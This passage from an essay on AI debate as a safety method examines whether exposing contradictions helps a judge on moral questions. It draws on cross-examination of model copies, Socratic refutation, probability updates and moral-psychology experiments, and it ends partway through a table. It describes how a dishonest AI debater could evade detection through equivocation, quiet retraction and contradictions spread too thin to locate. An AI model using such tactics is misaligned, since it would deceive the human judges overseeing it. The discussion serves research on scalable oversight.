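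The team's remedy was *cross-examination*. A debater can ask a copy of the opponent about any earlier claim. The copy is frozen at the moment the opponent made the claim, so it knows nothing about the rest of the debate. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the debater can later quote the answer to the judge. In the example, the copy answers that "between 5 and 10" means more than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then attacks the claim that there are two primes in that range, and the dishonest debater can no longer change what the phrase means.

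Such copies are easy to make when the debater is a language model. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that one can run the same model several times, or remove the earlier messages of the debate before asking the model the question.

Lying is harder for the copies because they cannot coordinate, which is much the same reason police interview suspects separately. Bob can read the transcript before he answers, so he can choose an answer that helps him now and fits what he said before. Five copies of Bob can't see each other's answers, so they will agree only if something settled the answer before Alice asked. If Bob was reporting a view he holds, that view may have settled it. If he was making up a story, he needed to work out its details in advance, including ones nobody had asked about yet.

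As Barnes and colleagues explain, a dishonest debater must therefore either give the same answer every time, which fixes its argument so that the opponent can attack the false part, or give different answers, which the opponent can show to the judge. Fixing the argument helps the judge less in a moral debate, because the false part may be a moral premise that the judge cannot check. A debater with a coherent but mistaken moral view can answer every copy's questions consistently.

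Agreement between copies is also weaker evidence than agreement between strangers, because copies share their training and may invent the same lie independently. Copies may also disagree without lying, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Under the team's rules, a debater can ask a question around ten times and choose which answer to show. If an honest copy gives its considered view 95% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten answers departs from that view is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In a moral debate, the judge would need to see all ten answers before calling one of them a contradiction.

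Human debaters can't make copies of themselves, so Barnes and colleagues devised a version with teams of two. Bob's partner leaves the room before the debate. If Alice suspects that Bob has adjusted an answer to suit the argument, his partner reads the debate only up to the original claim and answers the same question. Alice's partner then sees both answers, and her team wins if her partner can tell which one is Bob's. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version.

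In theory, cross-examination extends the range of problems that perfect debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class in which even a correct solution may be far too long for a judge to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a related result for debaters with realistic computing power. One debater writes out a long piece of reasoning, the other names one step that it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements needed stays the same however long the reasoning is. But the theorem assumes that those human judgements are correct, and in a moral debate the disputed step may be one that people judge unreliably.

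Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in the practical examples they tried, but that some dishonest strategy might still defeat it, probably by combining evasion with inconsistency.

### Finding a contradiction and failing to find one

Once Bob's claims are on record, the judge must check whether they conflict. The simplest way is to use propositional logic, which treats whole statements as either true or false and combines them with words such as "not" and "if". For the pack of bacon, let *s* stand for "buying this pack causes serious suffering for a trivial benefit" and *w* for "buying this pack is wrong". Applied to this purchase, U becomes "if *s* then *w*", F becomes "*s*", and P becomes "not *w*". Since *s* and *w* can each be true or false, there are four possibilities to check.

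| *s* | *w* | Claims that come out false |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | P |
| true | false | U |
| false | true | F and P |
| false | false | F |

Every row makes at least one of Bob's claims false, so the claims are inconsistent. If he had not conceded F, the last row would make his two remaining claims true. Logicians call such a row a *satisfying assignment*, and it proves that U and P are consistent with each other.

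Proving inconsistency and proving consistency take different kinds of evidence. Alice needs just one derivation to show that Bob's commitments are inconsistent. The judge can check it and ignore Bob's other claims, because adding claims to an inconsistent set never makes it consistent. If Alice searches for a derivation and finds none, Bob may still be inconsistent, since she may have missed one. To prove his commitments consistent in the propositional case, Bob has to produce a satisfying assignment, which the judge can check against his claims one at a time.

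Finding a satisfying assignment can be hard. If Bob's commitments involve forty separate statements, the table has 2⁴⁰ rows, which is more than a trillion. Programs can avoid checking most of them, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Comparing claims in pairs is much quicker, since forty commitments form only 780 pairs, but it would miss Bob's contradiction because any two of U, F and P are consistent. To find it, the judge would have to check the 9,880 groups of three, and some contradictions involve ten or more claims.

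A short derivation of the contradiction may not exist either. One famous inconsistent set consists of the claims that every pigeon in a group has a hole to itself and that there is one fewer hole than there are pigeons. A person can see the contradiction by counting, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that in resolution, a standard proof method for computers, the length of the shortest refutation grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Other methods refute this set quickly, but most experts suspect that every method has some hard cases.

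Words like "always" and "every" make contradictions even harder to check for, because they cover an unlimited number of cases. In full first-order logic, the standard logic for such claims, a search that runs long enough will eventually derive a contradiction from any inconsistent set. But work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 implies that no procedure can confirm consistency for every set that is consistent. Bob's three claims are too simple for this to matter. In practice he would defend himself by describing a situation in which everything he had said was true.

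A debate therefore works best when the accuser has to show how the contradiction follows from the other debater's claims. But a dishonest debater can then spread a contradiction over so many claims that the opponent suspects it but cannot locate it. In Barnes and colleagues' format, an argument counts as correct if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the related obfuscated arguments problem open.

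### Alice questions Bob

None of this would trouble Alice in the debate about meat, where her difficulty is getting the three claims on record. She starts well away from the subject by asking Bob whether it would be wrong to burn a dog with a cigarette for a moment's amusement. Bob says of course it would, and when she asks why, he answers that nobody may cause serious suffering for a trivial benefit. She asks whether he means always or usually. He says always, so that principle, U, goes into his commitment store.

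Next Alice describes a sow that spends months in a crate too narrow to turn round in. Bob agrees that this is serious suffering and that people who buy the meat help to cause it. She asks what he would have lost by having beans for lunch, and he says not much, since it was only a sandwich. She asks whether he would call the benefit trivial, and he says yes. She reads F out and he accepts the wording. P has been in his store since his opening answer. Alice names the three claims, leaves aside the other thirty-seven, and goes through the five lines.

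If Bob had seen this coming, he could have been vague. When asked whether the benefit was trivial, he might have said that the question was badly framed and that pleasures can't be weighed like that. Under Barnes and colleagues' answer to this tactic, a debater who won't say whether a claim is true can't rely on it later, because the opponent can show the judge the earlier non-answer. This works when the evasive debater needs the claim. But Alice needs F and Bob doesn't, so he loses nothing by refusing to discuss it. The judge could put more pressure on him by requiring him to argue for P as well as object to Alice's case. Barnes and colleagues did something similar by requiring both debaters to give an argument of two to four claims in each round.

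Bob might instead wait for the derivation and then claim that "trivial" meant "small" in F and "too small to justify the harm" in U. If Alice has cross-examination, she can ask copies of Bob, frozen when he accepted F, what "trivial" means in each claim. If they answer "small" both times, U forbids causing serious suffering for any small benefit, and the contradiction stands. If they answer "too small to justify the harm" both times, Bob has conceded that a sandwich doesn't justify what happened to the pig, and the contradiction still stands. Bob avoids the contradiction only if the copies give the same two meanings he did, without knowing why the difference matters.

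The judge can't simply punish ambiguity, because truthful debaters are ambiguous too. In the physics debates, a debater had 250 characters for a claim and all its supporting arguments, which is rarely enough to rule out every misreading. A truthful Bob might have used "trivial" in two senses without noticing. The copies would then give the mixed reading on their own, and the judge should accept it.

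Bob can also withdraw a claim. If he does so openly, by saying that U was too strong and that he should have said "usually", the record shows what he gave up and when. It is harder to catch him if he quietly starts saying "usually" and hopes nobody remembers the earlier wording. Preventing this is perhaps the most useful thing a commitment store does, and a computer can do it well.

Finally, Bob can dispute the formalisation, the translation of his words into logic. He may say that he meant P in the way people mean "dogs have four legs", which they still consider true after meeting a dog with three. On this reading P has exceptions, Tuesday's bacon may be one of them, and line 4 of the derivation fails. The derivation cannot show whether this is an excuse or a fair correction, because it starts only after somebody has translated the claims. Alice can protect herself by getting Bob to agree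 to the exact wording, including any exceptions, before he knows how she plans to use it. The same precaution matters when a program translates a debater's statements into formulas, because a contradiction between formulas the debater never saw may be the program's mistake.

### Accepting or contesting a conflict

Each of these evasions resembles something an honest person might do, so a workable procedure has to allow the honest version. Allen (2026) describes *Elenchus*, a system designed to do this. The name is the Greek word for Socrates's method of questioning people until they contradicted themselves. A human expert sets out a position as two lists, one of claims to assert and one of claims to deny. A language model then flags possible *tensions*, which are groups of assertions and denials that nobody can coherently hold together.

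The expert can respond to a tension by retracting a claim, refining its wording to remove the conflict, or contesting the tension by denying that the claims conflict. Each tension stays open until the expert has dealt with it. If the expert retracts or refines a claim, the system also records that the expert accepts the inference behind the tension.

Many of these tensions depend on what the words mean or on background assumptions, so they are not strict contradictions. When the expert accepts a tension, they in effect accept a bridge premise on the record. If Bob held Rachels's principle instead of U and accepted a tension between it and P, he would be agreeing that a sandwich is not a good enough reason to cause pain.

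Allen tried the system on a 350-word passage from PROV-O, a web standard for describing where data came from. The expert had helped edit the family of standards that includes PROV-O. The model extracted ten commitments from the passage and raised seven challenges. By the end, the expert had 19 commitments, had accepted nine inferences and had retracted one claim. Six of the seven challenges matched design problems that the standard's developers had documented separately. The case study shows that the procedure can run from start to finish, but its subject was unrelated to ethics, and Allen points out that it did not test whether the model could find tensions new to the expert.

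*Elenchus* can leave the final decision to the expert who is answering, because the expert wants a consistent position and gains nothing by contesting a real conflict. In a debate, Bob wants to win, so he would contest every tension Alice raised, and the judge would have to rule on each one, including those that rest on a moral bridge premise.

The system also deals with false alarms better than with missed conflicts. A false alarm takes up one turn, because the expert contests it and moves on. Allen concedes that if the model overlooks a tension, neither side may ever learn of it, and the model may miss the same kinds of tension every time. Two debaters trained in the same way would probably miss the same kinds too, so if Bob overlooks a contradiction in his own position, Alice may also overlook it.

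## What an exposed contradiction proves and how people respond to it

Alice reads out U, F and P and derives a contradiction from them, and the judge follows every line. Alice concludes that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. Bob accepts the derivation but withdraws F, because on reflection he thinks the pleasure of a bacon sandwich isn't trivial. Alice has shown that the three claims can't all be true, but her derivation gives no reason to prefer her way of resolving the conflict to his.

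### The problem of the elenchus

Plato's Socrates often argues as if exposing a contradiction in someone's beliefs also showed which belief was false. In the *Gorgias*, a teacher of rhetoric called Polus says that suffering injustice is worse than committing it. Socrates gets him to agree that committing injustice is more shameful, and that whatever is more shameful must be either more painful or worse. Committing injustice isn't more painful than suffering it, so it must be worse, which is the opposite of what Polus said. Socrates then claims to have proved his own view true.

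Gregory Vlastos, a historian of ancient philosophy, called this "the problem of the elenchus" in his 1983 article "The Socratic Elenchus". He described the usual pattern of these arguments in four steps.

1. Someone asserts a thesis that Socrates thinks is false.
2. Socrates gets that person to agree to some further claims, without arguing for them.
3. He shows that the further claims imply that the thesis is false.
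4. He announces that he has proved the thesis false.

Step 4 doesn't follow, because Polus could take back one of the further claims instead. Later in the dialogue, another character, Callicles, says that Polus should not have agreed that committing injustice is more shameful, and did so only because he was embarrassed to say what he thought.

As Dennis Potter explains, Vlastos distinguished the elenchus from a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which the thesis itself leads to a contradiction and so must be given up. Socrates needs additional premises to reach a contradiction, so he can only prove that the thesis and those premises are inconsistent together.

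Vlastos suggested that Socrates assumed that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that imply its opposite. If so, even if Polus withdrew what he said about shame, Socrates could use his other true beliefs to refute him again. Socrates had also tested his own moral beliefs in argument for years and found them consistent. On this assumption, any false belief among them would have conflicted with some of his true ones. He could therefore infer that all his moral beliefs were true and that Polus's thesis, which conflicted with them, was false.

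This solution depends heavily on the assumption, and Vlastos thought Socrates could support it only with his experience that everyone he had questioned who held a false moral belief had ended up contradicting themselves. But to know that those beliefs were false, Socrates already needed some way of telling true moral beliefs from false ones. His experience is also what one would expect if he was just better at arguing than the people he met. Someone who felt no shame about injustice might have held Polus's view without believing anything Socrates could use against it. Socrates's own beliefs might also have contained a contradiction, even if nobody had found one.

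Hugh Benson, another scholar of Socrates, rejects the solution because he thinks the elenchus can't refute an ethical thesis. According to *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), Benson holds that Socrates's immediate aim is to refute the other person's claim to have ethical knowledge. An inconsistency is enough for that, because people can only know what is true, and at least one of Polus's claims is false. So Polus doesn't know everything he claimed to know, although Socrates hasn't shown which of his claims are false.

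Benson's more modest conclusion is useful to a judge. If the judge was inclined to believe P because Bob seemed to have thought carefully about animals, Bob's contradiction weakens that reason. It doesn't give the judge a reason to believe Alice, who might contradict herself under the same questioning.

The philosopher Donald Davidson was more hopeful. In *Plato's Philosopher*, in the London Review of Books, he argued that Plato eventually regained confidence in using something like the Socratic method "to arrive at truth by way of consistency". Other scholars doubt that the problem is central to Plato's Socrates. *Does Socrates Have a Method?*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes Harold Tarrant's word counts, which show how rarely Plato uses *elenchos* and related words, and work by Michelle Carpenter and Ronald Polansky on the many purposes of Socrates's refutations. The logical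 gap between steps 3 and 4 exists regardless of what Plato intended.

### Arguing from an opponent's concessions

John Locke described the same kind of argument in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), as pressing a man "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". He called it *argumentum ad hominem*, which now usually means an attack on a person's character.

Alice's argument is ad hominem in Locke's sense. She didn't have to prove that causing serious suffering for a trivial benefit is always wrong, because Bob had granted it. But this means the argument only has force against people who, like Bob, accept both U and F. A judge who never believed F will think Bob ended up in a contradiction by conceding something he shouldn't have.

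Locke pointed out that showing someone else is wrong does not make a person right. Being shown an error may make someone readier to accept the truth, but Locke thought the truth itself had to come from proofs and evidence about the subject.

Alice doesn't need to believe the premises. She may think U is too strict, since "always" rules out exceptions she would allow, and still point out that Bob can't hold U along with F and P. A truthful debater, which asserts only what it believes, can therefore ask Bob whether he accepts U and derive the consequences without asserting U itself. It would stop being truthful if it then told the judge that U and F prove its own answer, because that proof would rely on a premise it rejects.

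### Ways to repair an inconsistent position

Bob can restore consistency by giving up a commitment or by changing one, and either counts as a *repair*. If his commitments form a minimal inconsistent set of *n* claims, removing any one of them is enough, so exactly *n* repairs remove a single claim. Bob has three such repairs for U, F and P, and only one gives up his answer. If Alice had needed ten of his commitments to derive the contradiction, he would have had ten such repairs, and nine would have kept his answer.

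This doesn't mean his answer has a one in three or one in ten chance of being the false claim, because the number of repairs depends on how Alice divided up her premises. She could have split F into two claims, one about suffering and one about benefit, without changing any facts about pigs. Some repairs are also much more believable than others.

Bob has more options if he changes a claim instead of removing it. He could weaken U from "always wrong" to "usually wrong", or limit P to people who can't easily buy anything else. The judge might find the weaker U more plausible than the original, in which case noticing the contradiction and fixing it has improved Bob's position.

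Contradictions can also overlap. Suppose Alice gets Bob to agree that buying cosmetics tested on rabbits causes serious suffering for a trivial benefit, and that buying them is not wrong. Together with U, these two claims form a second minimal inconsistent set. Bob can repair both sets by giving up U. If he wants to keep U, he has to give up either F or P and one of the two claims about cosmetics, which he can do in four ways. None of these five repairs removes more than necessary, but giving up U requires the fewest changes, so Alice has made it more tempting for Bob to drop the principle her whole argument relies on.

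### What the judge should believe afterwards

Some invented numbers show how a judge might distribute the blame. Suppose that before noticing the conflict, the judge gives U, F and P a probability of 0.9 each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the judge treats them as independent, so that learning about one would not change the probability of the others. The judge's probability that all three are true is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

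Alice's derivation rules that possibility out. The judge removes it and rescales the remaining possibilities, which had a total probability of 0.271, so that they add up to 1. If *p* is the judge's earlier credence in a claim, meaning the probability the judge gave it, and *q* is the probability the judge gave to all the claims being true, then

new credence = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

For each of Bob's claims, this is (0.9 − 0.729) / 0.271, or about 0.63. All three have become less believable by the same amount, but each is still more likely true than false.

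The result changes when the judge starts with different credences.

| Before: U, F, P | Chance that all are true, before | After: U | After: F | After: P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.486 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.16 |

In the second row, the judge starts with some doubt about F, perhaps because the pleasure of eating meat doesn't seem trivial. Alice wants to refute P, but P falls only from 0.9 to 0.81, while F falls to 0.22. The judge ends up believing that Bob was right about meat and was wrong to concede that the benefit was trivial.

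A judge who gives F a probability of 0.6 gives it a 0.4 chance of being false. The update divides each claim's chance of being false by the same number, 1 − *q*, so the claim the judge doubted most beforehand is still the most doubtful afterwards, and by a larger margin. Which claim the judge rejects therefore depends on the judge's prior moral credences, and two judges who follow the same derivation without a mistake can reject different claims.

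In the third row, which is the case Alice hopes for, the judge starts out undecided about P but confident of U and F, and the probability of P falls to 0.16. However, Alice could have argued directly from U and F to a judge this confident of them, whether or not Bob accepted them. The calculation only concerns whether the three claims are true, so Bob's commitments play no part in it. Bob's acceptance of U and F was still useful to Alice because he then couldn't argue against them without openly retracting something.

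When Alice adds the overlapping contradiction about cosmetics, she shows that Bob is even more inconsistent than he seemed, but she also helps his answer. If the judge starts with 0.9 confidence in each of the five claims and treats them as independent, the first contradiction lowers both U and P to 0.63. The second lowers U to about 0.25 and raises P back to about 0.80, because the judge has more reason to doubt a principle that conflicts with several of their other beliefs.

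A long derivation also casts less doubt on each claim. If ten claims, each with a probability of 0.9, turn out to be inconsistent, the probability of each falls only to about 0.85, because any of the other nine could be false instead. Alice does better with a short set of claims, especially if the judge finds all of them hard to deny except Bob's answer.

Real credences are rarely independent. A judge who is confident that buying meat is fine probably thinks so partly because pigs seem to matter less than people, which is also a reason to doubt U. And a judge who had already seen that the claims conflict would never have given all three a probability of 0.9. A weaker result still holds without the independence assumption. At most two of the three claims can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. The judge's probabilities originally added up to 2.7, so the judge has to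 lower them by at least 0.7 in total. The whole reduction could come from P, leaving it at 0.2, or from U, depending on the judge's other beliefs.

### Defeating an argument, a position or an answer

A debater's *position* is everything they have committed to, taken together. Exposing a strict contradiction always defeats Bob's position as it stands, because his commitments can't all be true. This is a fairly small achievement, since most people who talk long enough about a difficult subject probably contradict themselves somewhere, and a position includes minor remarks as well as the answer the judge cares about.

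Alice can also defeat Bob's argument for his answer without showing that the answer is false. Suppose Bob says that only beings that can reason can be wronged, that pigs can't reason, and that buying pork is therefore fine. Alice asks him about cruelty to a newborn baby. He agrees that it wrongs the baby, and that newborn babies can't reason. These claims contradict his first premise, so he will probably give it up. He then loses his argument, but buying pork may still be fine for some other reason. A judge who believed Bob's answer only because of that argument should now believe it less, while a judge who already gave the argument little weight has learned very little about whether the answer is true.

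To defeat Bob's answer, Alice needs a set of claims in which the judge has better reason to keep each of the others than to keep P. This is most likely when both debaters and the judge accept the other claims and would still accept them after seeing what they imply. If Bob still accepts U and F when challenged, and the judge believes them too, the judge has to reject P.

How much this supports Alice's answer depends on the question. "Is it wrong to buy factory-farmed meat?" has only two possible answers if both sides use "wrong" in the same sense, so a judge who rejects "no" has to accept "yes". Many moral questions have more than two. If the question is how much of their income rich people ought to give away, Bob might answer "none" and Alice "half". Refuting Bob should then make the judge somewhat more confident in Alice's answer, but also in the other remaining answers, such as a tenth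 or a quarter.

A judge who has to name a winner may still vote for Alice because Bob's position turned out to be inconsistent. That is a reasonable verdict on how well they argued, but it would be a mistake to read it as a verdict on how much rich people should give.

### One counterexample and a change of principle

The calculation describes how a judge could respond to an inconsistency. Psychologists have studied how people actually respond, mostly by asking them about a principle and a case that conflicts with it.

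In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested whether people would agree less with a moral principle after judging a case that conflicts with it. The principle was that when lives are at stake, people should always use "whatever means necessary" to keep as many people as possible alive. Most people strongly agree with this. Most also think a surgeon shouldn't kill one healthy person and give the organs to five dying patients, even though this would save the most lives.

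The researchers recruited 195 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Everyone judged six short stories. The last story was the transplant case for one group and a story unrelated to morality for the control group. Participants then rated their agreement with the principle on a slider without numbers, which made it hard to remember the rating and repeat it later. About six hours afterwards, 67 of them came back and rated it again.

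Participants who had read the transplant case agreed less with the principle. The difference between the groups was 0.79 standard deviations immediately after the stories and 0.59 after six hours, which psychologists usually call medium to large. Nobody had told the participants that their judgments conflicted or asked them to change anything.

A second experiment found the same pattern. It began with 373 people, 117 of whom were included in the final analysis. A randomly chosen person from the control group would agree with the principle more than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 82% of the time immediately and about 80% of the time after the delay, where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers also added groups who rated the principle only after the delay. Their figure was lower, at 67%, but it suggests that people had begun to revise the principle without anyone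 asking them about it.

Horne and colleagues offer this as a way around confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's beliefs and to explain away evidence that doesn't. People easily dismiss statistics from an opponent, but they may find it harder to dismiss their own judgment about a surgeon. This gives some support to Alice's way of arguing, which starts from things the other person already accepts.

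The evidence has limits. About two thirds of the participants in each experiment didn't return for the second part. Their initial ratings didn't differ reliably from those of the participants who returned, which makes it less likely that the dropouts biased the results but doesn't rule it out. Six hours is also a short time for a moral belief to last. And some participants may not have realised at first that "whatever means necessary" included killing an innocent person. Learning this would have given them a good reason to agree with the principle less, but that isn't quite the same as changing their minds about it.

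The participants were also under no pressure to defend anything. Horne and colleagues suggest that people with strong convictions, especially ones they have expressed in public, might instead deny that the case falls under their principle. A debater trying to win is in much the same position, so the experiment is a better guide to how an open-minded judge may react than to how Bob will.

It also doesn't show that the revised beliefs were closer to the truth. The participants kept their judgment about the surgeon and loosened the principle, as the calculation would predict if they were more confident in the judgment than in the principle. A committed utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most good overall, might say they should have kept the principle and revised the judgment.

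### The order in which people see the cases

The calculation depends heavily on the judge's starting credences, so it would help if they were stable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. They gave each person pairs of similar moral cases, such as diverting a runaway trolley and pushing a man into its path, and varied which case came first.

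People who judged pushing first usually said it was bad, and then tended to say diverting was equally bad. People who judged diverting first usually accepted it, but many didn't then accept pushing. Among philosophers, 73% rated the two cases the same when pushing came first, compared with 54% when diverting came first. This order effect was about as large for philosophers as for everyone else, and it was no smaller among the 91 respondents who had a doctorate in philosophy and specialised or claimed competence in ethics.

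The researchers then asked about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. Philosophers often use it to explain why diverting is permissible and pushing is not. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen diverting first, but only 46% if they had seen pushing first. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, the figures were 70% and 28%. Moral luck cases compare people who act identically but with different results, such as two drunk drivers of whom only one hits somebody.

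Schwitzgebel suggested that part of philosophers' skill is finding principles to justify judgments they have already made for other reasons. If he is right, a consistency check would miss the problem. The order of the questions could have led the same philosopher to rate the cases differently and accept the doctrine of double effect, or to rate them the same and reject it, and both positions are consistent.

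In 2015 the same researchers ran a larger study with 497 philosophers, 94% of them with doctorates in the subject, and 921 other people with graduate degrees. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports that the order of the cases again influenced people's judgments. Across both groups, 45% rated pushing and diverting the same when pushing came first, compared with 24% when diverting came first. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the rating for diverting rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, while the rating for pushing fell only from 5.5 to 5.2. The judgment that people held less firmly changed more, as in the calculation, although the calculation doesn't take the order of the questions into account.

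Half the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took roughly twice as long over the trolley cases as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or had held a stable opinion about them before the study.

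Wording also affected participants' choices. They read about a disaster and chose between a safe option and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Among philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when the description gave the number of people who would die, but only 32% did when it gave the number who would be saved.

The new study did not replicate the finding about double effect. Of the philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine when diverting came first and 62% when pushing or a similar case came first, a difference that could easily be chance. But the design had changed in several ways, and only 66 philosophers both took part under conditions close to the original ones and were unfamiliar with earlier research of this kind, too few for a useful comparison. The effect of order on judgments about particular cases has replicated, but its effect on philosophers' principles is uncertain.

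Some of the shift between cases could be reasonable, because a person may learn something from the first case that bears on the second. The question about double effect is a better test of whether order leaves people with different considered views, because everyone answered it after seeing both cases, but its result is the one that didn't replicate.

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists and laypeople for five biases, including some unrelated to order, and they describe the work in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post at Daily Nous. The ethicists were vulnerable to some of the biases but did slightly better than the laypeople in some cases. Expertise may therefore help a little, but relying on it would be unwise.

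Since Alice could sway a judge by asking about dogs before pigs, debate organisers could have a second judge hear the cases in the opposite order. If the two judges reject different claims, the organisers have a reason to distrust both verdicts.

### Defending an answer one has just rejected

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found that people can sincerely argue for the opposite of a moral view they stated minutes earlier. A debater that contradicts what it said yesterday may therefore be sincere, even though it looks dishonest.

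In one experiment, researchers stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to fill in a questionnaire on a clipboard. About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated statements on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether it was wrong to hide immigrants whom the government had ordered to leave. They used a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). When the participants turned the page, a lightly glued slip of paper came off and stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing different statements underneath. The ratings were unchanged, but two of the statements now meant the opposite. A participant who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

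The researchers asked the participants to read out three of their answers, including the two reversed ones, and explain them. Participants noticed, or later claimed to have noticed, a little under half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Those who noticed a reversal generally assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

Many of the others argued for the reversed answer. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the speakers' original answers. All three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view on at least one reversed statement. Participants also tended to argue more strongly when the altered rating was stronger.

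Participants also missed reversals on questions where they had real opinions. The missed reversals moved their answers by 4.4 points on average, and they missed nearly a third of the reversals on statements they had rated 1 or 9. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing. Politically active participants noticed more reversals in statements about current issues than in statements of general principles, perhaps because they had already argued about those issues.

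The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*, and it isn't unique to moral questions. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports replications in a variety of domains, and a later study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, applied the method to politics.

Hall and colleagues considered whether the participants had no real attitudes on these questions, but were reluctant to accept this because it would mean that about half of Swedes had no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also suggested, more charitably, that being able to see the case for the other side may be a strength on a subject as complicated as the conflict between Israel and Hamas, one of their examples.

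The experiment gives judges a reason not to treat a human debater's contradiction as proof of lying. The participants who reversed themselves had nothing to gain, and many gave reasons that would have sounded convincing to anyone who hadn't seen their first answer. The experiment also shows why a commitment store needs to be accurate, since the participants trusted a false written record of their answers over their own memories.

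## The argument that consistency favours the truthful debater

A contradiction among Bob's claims could be evidence about who is right, even though it doesn't show which claim is false. For that, debaters defending false answers would have to contradict themselves more often than debaters defending true ones. Kovařík and Carey expected that they would. They wrote that consistency "should typically advantage debaters that describe the true state of the world", and considered commitments critical to the success of debate.

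Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. Truths never contradict one another.
2. A false answer, pressed on enough linked questions, conflicts with something its defender has conceded or can't credibly deny.
3. The opponent can find the conflict.
4. The judge penalises it.

If all four hold, debate has a refutation advantage even on moral questions where the judge can't check a single moral premise.

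### Truthful debaters who contradict themselves

At least if moral claims can be true, truths are consistent with each other, because they all hold in the actual world and inconsistent claims could not. But a truthful debater may still sincerely assert some false claims.

David Makinson gave an example in "The Paradox of the Preface" (1965). An author has checked every claim in her long book and believes each one. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers surely does too. This contradicts the book's claims taken together. Yet she has no reason to give up any particular claim, and deleting the sentence from the preface would be arrogant. Makinson concluded that a person can rationally hold beliefs they know to be inconsistent.

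Alice is in the author's position after a long debate. If she has made forty commitments, and each independently has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. If Bob asks whether she thinks everything she has said is true, she should honestly answer "probably not". Bob can then derive a contradiction from her forty-one claims. The judge should ignore this contradiction, since Alice could have avoided it only by pretending to be infallible.

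It would help if debaters stated their confidence in each point, as Irving and colleagues proposed for arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. A debater who makes forty claims at 98% confidence each can consistently accept a 55% chance that at least one is wrong. Unfortunately, this protects Bob as well. His probabilities for U, F and P conflict only if they add up to more than 2, so he could hold all three at 65% confidence without contradicting himself.

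Makinson's author contradicts herself only because she admits that she is fallible. People also contradict themselves because some moral beliefs that most of them find attractive can't all be true. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems of this kind in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of them uses four conditions, which in plain words are roughly these:

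- Addition: It doesn't make things worse to benefit everyone who already exists and also create extra people whose lives are worth living.
- Equality: If some people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for everyone to share a level slightly above that of the badly off.
- Dominance: If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, then the first is better.
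- Quality: Some possible population of people with wonderful lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.

To illustrate the conflict, suppose wonderful lives score 100 on a welfare scale and lives that score 1, 2 or 3 are barely worth living.

1. By Quality, some population at 100 is at least as good as any population at 1, 2 or 3. Suppose it contains a million people.
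2. Raise those people to 101 and add a very large number of people at 1. By Addition, the result is at least as good as the original.
3. By Equality, if the added group is large enough, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at 2.
4. By Dominance, it would be better still for everyone to be at 3.
5. So a huge population at 3 is better than the million people at 100, which contradicts Quality.

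The derivation also assumes that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A few philosophers would rather reject this assumption than any of the four conditions. Someone who accepts everything in the derivation has at least one false belief, but their view on whether to buy bacon may still be correct.

The opponent in the bacon debate probably accepts the same four conditions, so Alice and Bob can each expose this contradiction in the other's beliefs. That doesn't help the judge decide who is right about eating meat. A contradiction is evidence about who is right only if defenders of one answer are more likely to hold the contradictory beliefs than defenders of the other.

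### How often a false answer survives questioning

A simple model shows how many questions Alice might need. Suppose she asks Bob *k* questions linked to his false answer, and each one, independently of the others, has a probability *p* of exposing a contradiction. Bob escapes all of them with probability

(1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.1 and *k* is 20, the chance that Bob isn't caught is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Twenty questions will probably catch him, even though any single question is unlikely to. The result changes a great deal with *p*.

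| Chance that each question exposes Bob | Chance that he escapes 20 questions | Questions needed to reduce that chance to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 20 |
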